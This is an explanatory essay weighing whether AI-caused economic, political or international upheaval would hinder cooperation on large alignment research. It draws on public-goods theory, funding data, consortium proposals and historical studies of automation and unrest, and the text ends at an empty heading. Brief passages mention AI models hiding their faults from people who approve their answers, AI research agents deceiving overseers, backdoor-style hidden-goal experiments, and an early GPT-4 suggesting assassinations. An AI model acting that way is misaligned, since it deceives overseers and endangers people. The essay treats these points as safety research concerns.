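# Would upheaval caused by AI make it harder to cooperate on large safety research projects?

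## What is claimed, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to throw economies, politics and international relations into disorder before anyone knows how to make it safe. They argue that this disorder will make it harder for companies and governments to cooperate on the expensive research that safety requires. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Catastrophe through Chaos*, describes one version, in which many AI-related problems worsen at once, leaders decide under time pressure, and "society fails to coordinate". Critics answer that a common danger brings rivals together, that the research needs less cooperation than these writers suppose, or that disorder would slow AI development as much as it slowed safety research.

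### Alignment research and large projects

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than people. Developers can check a model today by having an expert read its answers, but this fails once the model produces work that no expert can follow. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that methods suited to current models "may not hold up tomorrow". One of the funded projects comes from the non-profit LawZero, which is developing a system where one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with the two communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

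A large safety research project is an alignment effort that needs so much money, computing power or staff that several companies or governments must commit to it for years, or one must commit a large share of its resources. A small team with a modest grant can do a good deal of other alignment research.

In a hypothetical project, four AI companies and three governments set up a joint alignment laboratory for five years. Each company contributes a tenth of its computing power and lends a hundred researchers. The governments pay the salaries and build a secure data centre. The staff train large models purely to study them. One group plants a hidden goal in a model and another tries to find it, and they repeat the test as the models grow more capable. Every member receives the results.

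A tenth of a company's computing power is a lot to give up. In the baseline scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a leading AI company uses 50 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety. To give safety another tenth, such a company would have to take chips away from paying customers or from its next model. Gan recounts that OpenAI made a pledge on this scale in 2023, promising to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years.

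The members of the laboratory have to coordinate, which means making and keeping commitments that benefit them jointly but that each is tempted to break. Suppose that each of the four companies can contribute $10 billion, and that every dollar spent brings each company 40 cents' worth of safety. If all four contribute, each receives $16 billion in benefits and comes out $6 billion ahead. If one holds back while the others contribute, it pays nothing and comes out $12 billion ahead. If all four reason this way, none contributes and they get nothing. According to the essay *Alignment is not all you need*, global coordination is especially difficult when defectors stand to gain a great deal and enforcement is weak.

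Existing joint efforts are far smaller than the imagined laboratory. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs, has raised £27 million from governments, companies and foundations. OpenAI, one of the contributors, puts a typical grant at between £50,000 and £1 million. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) also lists £5 million in cloud computing credits. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a larger sum, but it goes from a single funder to a single research organisation, and $52 million of it depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts US companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at over $300 billion, several thousand times the Alignment Project's funds. The *Blueprint* proposes that a group of countries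 pool their resources, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, but to build advanced AI rather than to do safety research.

Any such project also has to finish in time. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, can take years if it is slow, or days to months if it is fast. Gan models a takeoff that, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Hobbhahn assumes a transition of between six months and three years. A five-year laboratory would run longer than either, so its members would have to start well before takeoff to have results when they needed them.

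### Upheaval as a risk factor

Upheaval, or destabilisation, is a rapid loss of political, economic or international order. It does not include ordinary change, such as a trade that shrinks over thirty years or an election that replaces one government with another.

Economic upheaval includes mass unemployment and the collapse of a banking system. Domestic political upheaval includes a coup, or a disputed election that leaves two people claiming the same office. The clearest example of international upheaval is a war between major powers, and another is the sudden break-up of an alliance. The distinction matters because these kinds of upheaval affect different members of a joint project. A war between the United States and China would split a laboratory that had both countries as members, but might leave a laboratory of allies intact. Mass unemployment could strain every member's budget without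 turning them against each other.

One kind of upheaval can also lead to another. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that AI might replace much human labour and leave governments unsure how to support people who no longer earn wages. Distressed countries might then turn to radical policies or new ideologies, and the social pressure could reduce humanity's ability to deal with other dangers.

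Ord calls a condition of this sort a risk factor. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without being the catastrophe itself. The standard example is great-power war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the war might not be an existential risk, but it could push the countries fighting it towards nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or towards funding new and more dangerous ones.

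The size of a risk factor is how much total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. Ord told Fitch that ruling out great-power war might remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. If the total were 20 percent, it would drop to 18 percent.

In the argument about safety research, upheaval makes a catastrophe from AI more likely by damaging one defence against it. This is the second half of Ord's definition, the weakened response. The opposite of a risk factor is a security factor, which EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines as something that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. Upheaval that frightened rivals into working together would be at least partly a security factor.

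### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises, and the failure of any one of them is enough to defeat it.

1. A good outcome from AI needs safety research that several parties must commit to. If one company or a scattering of small teams can do the work, upheaval can ruin cooperation and leave safety unharmed.
2. AI will cause serious upheaval before researchers finish that work. If the upheaval comes later or never comes, the research escapes it.
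3. Upheaval lowers the parties' ability or willingness to commit. If companies and governments make and keep agreements as readily in disorder as in calm, the upheaval does the project no harm.
4. Nothing offsets the loss, neither cooperation that the danger itself prompts nor an equal slowing of AI development. If either makes up for what upheaval destroys, the world is no worse placed to make AI safe.

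The first premise depends largely on the word "commit", which requires parties to bind themselves to each other. OpenAI has said that no single organisation can achieve safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Resolution says that aligning superintelligence will take "the best effort our civilization can muster". Many organisations working separately and reading one another's papers would fit both descriptions, but they would not satisfy the premise.

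The premise about timing depends on when the upheaval starts relative to when the research ends, and on AI being the cause. A war over a territorial dispute might show how war affects joint research, but it would not be evidence that AI causes wars. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do suggest how AI could cause international trouble. They write that a growing sense of an arms race between technological superpowers may inhibit international coordination and discourage safety precautions, and could raise the chance of armed conflict.

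A government might lose the ability to cooperate but not the willingness, for example if it runs out of money but still wants a shared laboratory to succeed. It might also become unwilling despite having plenty of money, because it no longer trusts the country it shares the laboratory with.

The two possible offsets work in different ways. If danger brought in as many partners as disorder drove out, cooperation would be no harder on balance. Slower AI development would leave cooperation just as hard but give it longer to succeed, so a person can accept that upheaval makes cooperation harder and still deny that it makes AI more dangerous. The outcome depends on whether upheaval delays safety research more than AI development. Suppose developers will build a dangerous system in 2031 and researchers will know how to make it safe in 2032, a gap of one year. If a war delays both by three years,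 the gap stays the same. If it delays the research by three years and the system by only one, the gap grows to three years.

An argument can be unlikely to hold even when each of its four premises is plausible. Someone who gives the first premise a 70 percent chance, and each later one a 70 percent chance if the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all four hold at about 24 percent.

### Producing research, adopting it and waiting for it

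"Cooperation on AI safety" can mean that companies and governments produce research together, that they agree to adopt its results, or that they agree to hold back more capable systems until the research is done. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the catastrophic risks of the most capable models create an urgent need for "coordinated safety measures", a phrase that on its own could mean any of the three.

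The imagined laboratory is a way to produce research. Suppose that in its fourth year the staff discover a training method that makes models far more trustworthy but a fifth more expensive. Every developer, including those that never joined, then has to decide whether to pay the extra cost. *Alignment is not all you need* makes this point by treating solving the alignment problem and getting everyone to deploy only aligned systems as separate achievements. If the method needs two more years of work, the members may also have to keep their newest models off the market until it is ready, while competitors continue to advance. Deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, so that safety work can keep up, is called pacing.

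Two developments in 2026 concern adopting existing safety research and waiting for more. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Common standards are a way to adopt what researchers have already learned. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. A slowdown would give researchers more time, but somebody would still have to supply the chips and staff for their work.

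In Gan's model, a single company can produce more safety research without waiting. If it takes the extra computing power for safety from its customers, each new level of capability arrives on the same date as before. If it takes the computing power from capability research, it both produces more safety research and waits, because its next models come later.

The incentives to defect also differ. A company that leaves the joint laboratory takes its chips with it, but the others keep the findings so far. A company that breaks a pause may take the lead, which gives its rivals a reason to break it too. A government might therefore fund joint research but refuse any limit on its own developers, or accept a limit but fund no joint research. Evidence that upheaval helps or hinders one of these activities is, by itself, only weak evidence about the others.

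### Harder, not impossible

The claim is that upheaval makes cooperation harder, whether by a little or a lot. It would be true if upheaval cut the laboratory's membership from seven to four, or if it led all seven members to halve their contributions, sign two years late, or leave in the third year. Testing the claim requires comparing what the parties do during upheaval with what they would have done in calmer conditions. A joint project that survived a war would not refute the claim, since it might have done far more in peacetime, and a project that collapsed during a war might have collapsed anyway. If the parties would have contributed next to nothing in calmer conditions, upheaval could not reduce their cooperation by much.

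Partial losses matter because safety research reduces danger by degrees. Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe when development runs at full speed, and calculates that extra safety computing, paid for by customers and concentrated early in the takeoff period, would lower it to 51 percent. With an assumed starting point of 25 percent, the same programme lowers it to 14 percent. The starting figures are not forecasts. But in a model of this kind, upheaval that removed some of the extra computing power would make the reduction in risk smaller, even if the research continued.

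## How much cooperation does alignment research need?

One way to test the first premise, that safety research needs several parties to commit to it, is to ask whether the others could finish the work if one member dropped out. If they could, upheaval would not do much harm unless it drove nearly everyone away, but if they couldn't, losing a single member would do serious harm.

### Types of public good

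A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person benefiting doesn't reduce the benefit to others. Clean air is the usual example, and protection from a catastrophic AI system would be another.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in ways other than the simple sum economists had traditionally assumed. Only the largest contribution to a best-shot good counts, because one success serves everyone. The amount of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. There are also threshold goods, which need a minimum number of contributors, such as a joint project that can survive one departure but not two.

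The economist Scott Barrett applied this thinking to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives the example of a missile system for diverting an asteroid, which one country could build for the whole world. Eradicating polio, by contrast, requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change lies in between, because it requires the large emitters but not small ones such as Monaco.

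Barrett also connects weakest-link goods to upheaval. A failed state may be unable to do its part in eradicating a disease, which gives every other country a reason to want it stable. According to Anomaly, Barrett suggests that a stable community of states might itself be a public good.

### An example with six parties

Suppose six parties promise to contribute to a safety effort, and each keeps its promise with a probability of 0.9 in calm conditions and 0.7 in upheaval. Upheaval then lowers the chance that all six keep their promises from 53 percent (0.9⁶) to 12 percent (0.7⁶). The chance that at least one does stays above 99.9 percent (1 − 0.1⁶ in calm conditions and 1 − 0.3⁶ in upheaval). For a project that needs at least five, the chance of success in calm conditions is 89 percent, which is 0.9⁶ plus the chance that exactly one party drops out (6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1).

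| Parties needed | Calm | Upheaval, parties fail independently | Upheaval, one shock can remove all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of six (best-shot) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 78% |
| Five of six (threshold) | 89% | 42% | 69% |
| All six (weakest-link) | 53% | 12% | 41% |

In the calm column and the first upheaval column, the parties fail independently, so one government's collapse makes no other member more likely to leave. In the last column, upheaval instead brings a 22 percent chance of a shock that removes all six parties at once, and otherwise each party behaves as it would in calm conditions. Each party still keeps its promise 70 percent of the time. Compared with independent failures at the same rate, best-shot projects do much worse, because one event can remove all the backups, while projects that need most or all of the parties do better. A worldwide financial crash would be a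 shock of this kind, while a coup in one member country would be closer to an independent failure.

The best-shot row also overstates research's chance of success, because it counts a kept promise as a success even though a laboratory can work for five years and find nothing. If each party that stays has only a 20 percent chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one finds one is 70 percent in calm conditions and 60 percent in upheaval, again assuming independence. Upheaval still harms this kind of research less than a project that needs everyone, but the harm is no longer negligible.

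The table leaves out the temptation to let others contribute instead. Hirshleifer showed that this problem is milder for weakest-link goods, where anyone who holds back lowers the total for everyone, including themselves. It is worse for best-shot goods, where each party can hope that another will do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction by having people contribute in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it. So if alignment research is a best-shot good, upheaval will not easily stop it, but the parties may underfund it even without upheaval.

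### Which type is alignment research?

The search for a way to train trustworthy models looks mostly like a best-shot problem, because once one group publishes a method, every developer can use it. Resolution, the research organisation with the $160 million grant, says it is pursuing a portfolio of approaches that could all fail, in the hope that any one success would give more confidence that advanced AI will be safe.

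But alignment may not have a single solution that one group can find alone. In a technique called debate, AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge work they could not check unaided. Theorists might show that honest argument is the best strategy, but Resolution points out that this result is useless if practical training never produces systems that play that strategy. People who study how neural networks learn would have to find out whether it does. Debate therefore needs both groups, and losing either one could make the other's work unusable.

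Resolution responds by putting both groups in one organisation. It argues that if separate organisations share ideas only every six months, they will get through very few rounds of exchange before superintelligence arrives. This approach requires researchers to cooperate closely but needs little commitment between institutions. Resolution says its sole funder, the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, confirmed its grant six weeks after their first conversation.

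Alignment findings may not always be shared. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn that some are "dual-use", meaning they could also help developers build more powerful systems, and recommend considering whether to share these only with groups working to reduce AI risks. For example, a reckless developer could take a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller, more understandable model and apply it to the largest models. A company might also keep a method secret because it is valuable. If countries or companies hide their findings from each other, one success no longer benefits everyone, and each bloc has to make its own discoveries with fewer researchers.

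Companies have a reason to fund some alignment work without partners. Guest and colleagues note that a model that does what its developer intends is more useful as well as less dangerous. They give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback in two rounds. The first made the model as helpful as possible. When a tester posing as an anti-AI radical tried that version, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field, by name. The second round made the model less harmful. OpenAI would have paid for the first round anyway for commercial reasons, and probably for much of the second, since few companies want to sell a product that suggests killing people. Joint funding matters most for work that reduces large-scale risks without making products much more useful, which Guest and colleagues expect to be neglected.

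### What exists and what it costs

Most of today's joint efforts hand out grants. The Alignment Project's £27 million averages about £450,000 for each of its 60 projects. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so plenty of people wanted to do the work, although Resolution reports a shortage of researchers experienced enough to found new teams.

The UK AI Security Institute had said that applications for another round of *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer. On the project's website, it now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, without giving a reason, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Several members of the team that ran the project have left to start Resolution. Joint programmes can lapse in fairly ordinary conditions, so if one lapsed during upheaval, the upheaval would not necessarily be the cause.

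The AI companies' own joint fund is smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and in October 2023 they and several philanthropists put a little over $10 million into an AI Safety Fund. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second round gave 11 recipients a total of more than $5 million, and the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects". The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in 2025 that it was closing, but the fund continued with the Forum managing it.

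For comparison, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of the whole AI Safety Fund in a little over two hours. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI reports contributing $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about 0.015 percent of its computing commitment.

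The comparison leaves out the companies' own safety teams, which do a lot of alignment research. Outsiders have trouble estimating how much that research costs. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* approaches the problem by using a language model to sort each company's publications into safety and other work based on their titles. This is a reasonable way to compare what companies publish, but it counts a short paper the same as a long experiment on thousands of chips.

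The existing funders probably would not fail independently of one another. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, supports both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund. It is also one of the main backers named in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from another safety research organisation. Coefficient Giving, which is Resolution's only funder, is another of the main backers named there.

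Much of the new money that safety researchers hope for also depends on how well AI companies do. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written up after Anthropic's shares began trading, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted passed on a 10 percent estimate of the chance of such a fall from Anthropic's model Claude, and thought the true chance was, if anything, higher. Chen suspects that large individual donors are heavily exposed to AI as well. A crash like this would be the common shock in the last column of the table. Dozens of research groups could lose their funding in the same month, even if all of them were competent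 and willing to continue.

Researchers have found it easier to agree on what to study. Scientists from several countries, including the United States and China, drew up the Singapore Consensus (2025), which sorts shared priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It is useful for seeing where rivals' interests overlap, but it doesn't commit anyone to providing money, chips or staff.

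The largest AI companies could each pay for a big alignment programme alone, so small joint budgets do not show that the work needs partners. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, about 800 times Resolution's grant. If OpenAI gave a tenth of its 2026 computing budget to alignment, it would spend $5 billion a year. But these companies may lack a reason to pay for such a programme if their rivals are not doing the same.

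### The extra cost of a safe system

Once somebody has found a good method, other developers have to use it. A safe system may need more computing power than an unsafe one, take months longer to build or have fewer abilities. Researchers call this disadvantage the safety tax or alignment tax. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, observe that customers find a system more attractive if it is connected directly to the internet and has more computing power. A developer that avoids both for safety reasons loses business to competitors.

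The need for cooperation depends heavily on the size of the alignment tax, the added cost of using an alignment method. A method that added 1 percent to a $50 billion computing bill would cost $500 million a year, which a company might accept to protect its reputation. At 20 percent the cost would be $10 billion, and a rival that skipped the method could spend that money on a better model. If a method made models more useful, as some alignment work does, the tax could be negative, and developers would adopt the method without any agreement.

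Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can give up a dangerous technology together. But ozone was a favourable case because, as Anomaly points out, those chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels costs far more. Once enough countries had joined, the treaty also imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change placed its obligations on 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others benefit without contributing. Nobody yet knows whether AI will be more like ozone or climate change. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence so far for the safer designs they favour.

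Adoption is close to a weakest-link good, because one developer's dangerous system can harm people everywhere, however careful the others are. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much developers differ on safety. It gave Anthropic the highest grade and failed xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, so no single government could bring all the failing companies up to standard. The grades should be treated with some caution, since the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and relies largely on what companies publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of the nine companies, including the three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey, so a poor grade could partly reflect secrecy.

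Only developers with enough chips and skill to build something dangerous need to cooperate. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim, quoted by Hausenloy and colleagues, estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather the computing power for the most advanced models. If 30 developers each independently had a 0.9 probability of adopting a costly method, there would be about a 4 percent chance that all of them did so. Voluntary adoption on that scale would probably fail even in calm conditions, so upheaval would make little difference.

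Laws could change those odds. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, under which a regulator could block the release of a system that posed more risk than society would accept. The important commitments would then come from the few governments with authority over the most capable developers. Upheaval could seriously weaken licensing, because a government fighting for its survival may stop inspecting data centres.

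Such rules matter more when alignment research only partly succeeds. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for everyone else. A half-working method that spread freely could therefore increase the danger, even if every developer adopted it.

Waiting for research to finish is a weakest-link problem, just as adopting it is. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear in its filing that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does too.

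### A "CERN for AI" and a single developer

Proposals for large joint projects differ in which of these activities they cover. Guest and colleagues list several proposals from 2023 for a "CERN for AI safety", an international laboratory that would do safety research for its members. It would not stop anyone outside it from building AI. It could continue after losing a member, as long as it still had enough money, chips and access to advanced models.

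The usual argument for such a laboratory is that the work is too big for one country. This is true of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France, which Hausenloy and colleagues say no single nation could replicate. The argument is less convincing for alignment research, because one company has $131 billion on hand. A shared laboratory might still be worth having, because its staff could study several companies' models and outsiders might trust its findings more than a developer's own. For those purposes, the members' willingness to grant access would matter more than their money.

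The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, MAGIC, goes much further. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any country could join the treaty, and the authors imagine the United States and China leading an initial coalition. Research staff would have to pass strict selection and security checks, and would work at a highly secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, or at a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They would first try to make provably safe systems that are no more capable than existing ones, and would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. All member countries would share the benefits, such as new medicines. The proposal gives no budget.

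Signatory countries would ban training runs outside MAGIC that exceed a set amount of computation. The authors suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Companies that rent out computing power would have to block larger runs, and signatories would restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that had not signed. As developers learned to get more out of each chip, the limit would have to fall, and inspectors would have to watch more data centres.

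*Taking control* (2023), which also advocates MAGIC, pairs research with the ban because a worldwide cap on computing power would let MAGIC study how to control powerful systems without racing anyone. Relying on the cap makes the project far more exposed to upheaval than a shared laboratory would be. The remaining scientists could continue their experiments if a small member left, but if China or the United States left and began large training runs, the others would have to choose between falling behind and abandoning their caution. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether a ban is politically feasible, though they suggest it could begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries.

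They also accept that concentrating research may slow it down, since a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. The strongest reason to have a single developer is therefore to make everyone wait. A single developer could well be worse than many separate teams at producing alignment research.

### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do alignment research could further reduce the need for partners. The imagined laboratory borrowed a hundred researchers from each of four companies, but a much smaller staff could run a comparable programme if AI agents can do most of the work. Resolution is attempting something like this and plans to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch. It says the time has come because AI systems have become much better at writing code since late 2025, so they can run experiments, and because they have begun to settle open mathematical problems,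 including a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

The cost then shifts from salaries to computing. Resolution initially set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and is preparing to seek at least ten times as much if it can show that many lines of automated research work in parallel. That would be more than a billion dollars, which is a lot for a charity but a small part of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026.

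An independent group also needs access to the best models, so money may not be enough. Resolution predicts that companies will keep some of their most advanced systems from wide release for significant periods after building them. A company might refuse to share such a system with outsiders whose security is poor, or might be unable to share it if somebody else, presumably a government, has a say in who gets access. A security scare or a new government policy could therefore cut off even a well-funded group from its most important tool. A company that uses its own models does not have this problem, though it may be less willing to publish evidence that those models are unsafe.

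People also have to judge whether the results are good. When it launched, Resolution wrote that AI systems were still worse than the best human researchers at deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. Checking proofs and testing theories against experiments will catch some errors, but mistakes of judgement can be very hard to spot. Resolution is not confident that automation will succeed in time, even if none of the AI systems tries to deceive anyone.

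The timing problem would remain even if the research were excellent, because the same agents can also work on making AI more capable. Mowshowitz describes having AI improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan. Suppose agents make both kinds of research ten times faster. An alignment project that would have taken five years then takes six months, but developers also make five years of capabilities progress in that time. If a company could not finish the alignment work in time by moving more of its own chips to it, the company would have to delay its next models. The delay would protect people only if other developers capable of building equally dangerous systems also waited.

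## Will AI cause upheaval before the research is done?

The second premise is that AI will cause serious upheaval before researchers finish the work that needs cooperation. The upheaval would also have to come before developers built a catastrophic system. If they built one in 2029, mass unemployment in 2032 would come too late to affect safety, even if the research was still unfinished.

### How takeoff speed changes the order of events

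Suppose takeoff lasts three months. When a company first builds an AI that can do most human work, nearly everyone still has a job, because employers have had no time to reorganise. Three months later, AI is far beyond human ability. There has been little upheaval, but governments have had almost no time to respond. If takeoff lasts six years, employers can replace millions of workers and voters can turn against several governments before the most dangerous systems exist. But governments also have time to pass laws and sign treaties, and researchers have time to study AI that is close to the dangerous kind.

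Many people who work on AI safety think a slow takeoff is safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two writers from outside OpenAI, reconstructs that company's reasons for this view, though neither writer fully accepts them. A slow takeoff gives society time to deal with powerful AI and any destabilisation it causes, and lets companies coordinate once the danger is clear. Researchers can use each generation of models to help align the next, which works best if no generation is a big jump from the last. The paper also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, and regulators, who usually react to events, have something to react to.

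They acknowledged that a slow takeoff would probably involve more developers and spread powerful models more widely, which would make agreements harder to reach. They hoped an early start would help, because only a handful of companies were leading when they wrote, all Western. One reader replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can't simply choose a slow one.

Takeoff speed also affects who does the safety research. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was before, so people who already worry about catastrophe do most of the work. In a slow takeoff, companies run into milder versions of the same problems in ordinary products and pay large numbers of people to fix them. Upheaval in a slow takeoff would therefore disrupt a research effort much larger than today's and better able to withstand losing some of its members.

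Sceptics doubt that all those people would work on the right problems. Companies have most reason to fix the faults that customers notice, and a model trained to give answers that people approve of may learn to hide its faults. People may also take warnings less seriously with each year that passes without a catastrophe. Extra researchers can't always make up for lost time, because some experiments depend on the results of others.

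AI is most likely to cause upheaval before the research is done if takeoff lasts a few years. A takeoff of weeks would leave no time for upheaval, and one of several decades would let most people adjust. How likely upheaval is within a few years depends on how long job losses take to lead to disorder, which economists have studied for earlier machines.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

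In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to riot. The Captain Swing riots, as they became known, spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. They were the largest wave of unrest in English history. The army eventually put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks, helped cause the riots. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. They searched almost 119,000 newspaper issues for advertisements mentioning the machines, added machines recorded in agricultural surveys, and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1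 percent of parishes with a machine on record and 13.6 percent of those without one.

On its own, this comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Soil type itself gives people no reason to riot, and before 1830 parishes with heavy soil had been about as peaceful as the rest. Once the machines had spread, parishes with lighter soil had both more machines and more riots. This is good evidence that the machines were one of the causes of the riots.

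The size of the effect is much less certain. A simple comparison links each recorded machine to about 0.4 extra riots, while the method using soil gives 6.4. The higher figure implies that the machines caused more riots than actually happened, because parishes had an average of 0.062 recorded machines, which at 6.4 riots each would make 0.39 riots per parish, and the true average was 0.31. A likely explanation is that for each recorded machine there were several others that no newspaper mentioned. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had advertisements mentioning one.

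A machine's effect was only a third as large in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the other half, presumably because labourers there could leave for other work. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed common land that labourers used to keep animals on. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive. There was also bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire and said the question is why the forest was dry, since someone is always going to throw a match.

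Threshing machines took decades to lead to riots. Andrew Meikle invented the machine in 1786, farmers began buying it more quickly after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable, and the riots came about 20 years later. The riots were serious unrest, but at most a mild case of upheaval, because 86 percent of parishes had no riot and the government stayed in control.

### Robots and votes

In a modern democracy, people who lose out to machines can vote against the government instead of rioting. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 US presidential election. They scored each part of the country on its exposure to robots, based on the industries its people worked in and how quickly those industries adopted robots nationwide between 2011 and 2015. They compared these scores with the change in the Republican vote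 since 2012.

Across 3,108 counties, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose more where exposure to robots had risen more. In the simplest comparison, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a gain of 2.0 percentage points. The estimate fell to 0.5 points when the researchers accounted for differences in education, industry, foreign trade and other factors, and compared only counties in the same state. Their preferred estimate, 1.3 points, relied on the industries each area had in 1980, which recent local events could not have affected.

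Frey and colleagues then calculated that if exposure to robots had risen by 95 percent less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the Electoral College, by 278 votes to 260. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points, and without it she would have lost the election. Trump carried the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, which means many other influences could also have decided the result.

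*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found a similar pattern among voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure to robots, the study estimated which jobs they would probably have held before the robots came, given their background and the local labour market. It combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was adopting robots. The study didn't use people's current jobs because automation may already have changed them. For example, someone who would once have worked in a car factory might now serve fast food, and would wrongly appear to be unaffected by robots.

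People more exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers work, people three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking were 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than people a quarter of the way up. That is a large difference for parties that averaged around 5 percent support. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The researchers told PsyPost that automation was only one of several processes behind this political change.

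*We Were The Robots*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), found that left-wing parties gained nothing from automation, even though people in threatened jobs tend to want more redistribution. The researchers suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of compensation, and that workers had become less attached to the left because trade unions were weaker. Nationalist parties made a general promise to protect voters and take back control from forces such as trade and technology.

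Neither the American nor the European result was an upheaval. Trump took office through an ordinary election, and a party that grows from 5 to 8 percent usually stays in opposition. These shifts could still affect a multinational laboratory if they put a government that distrusts international projects in power.

### Financial crises

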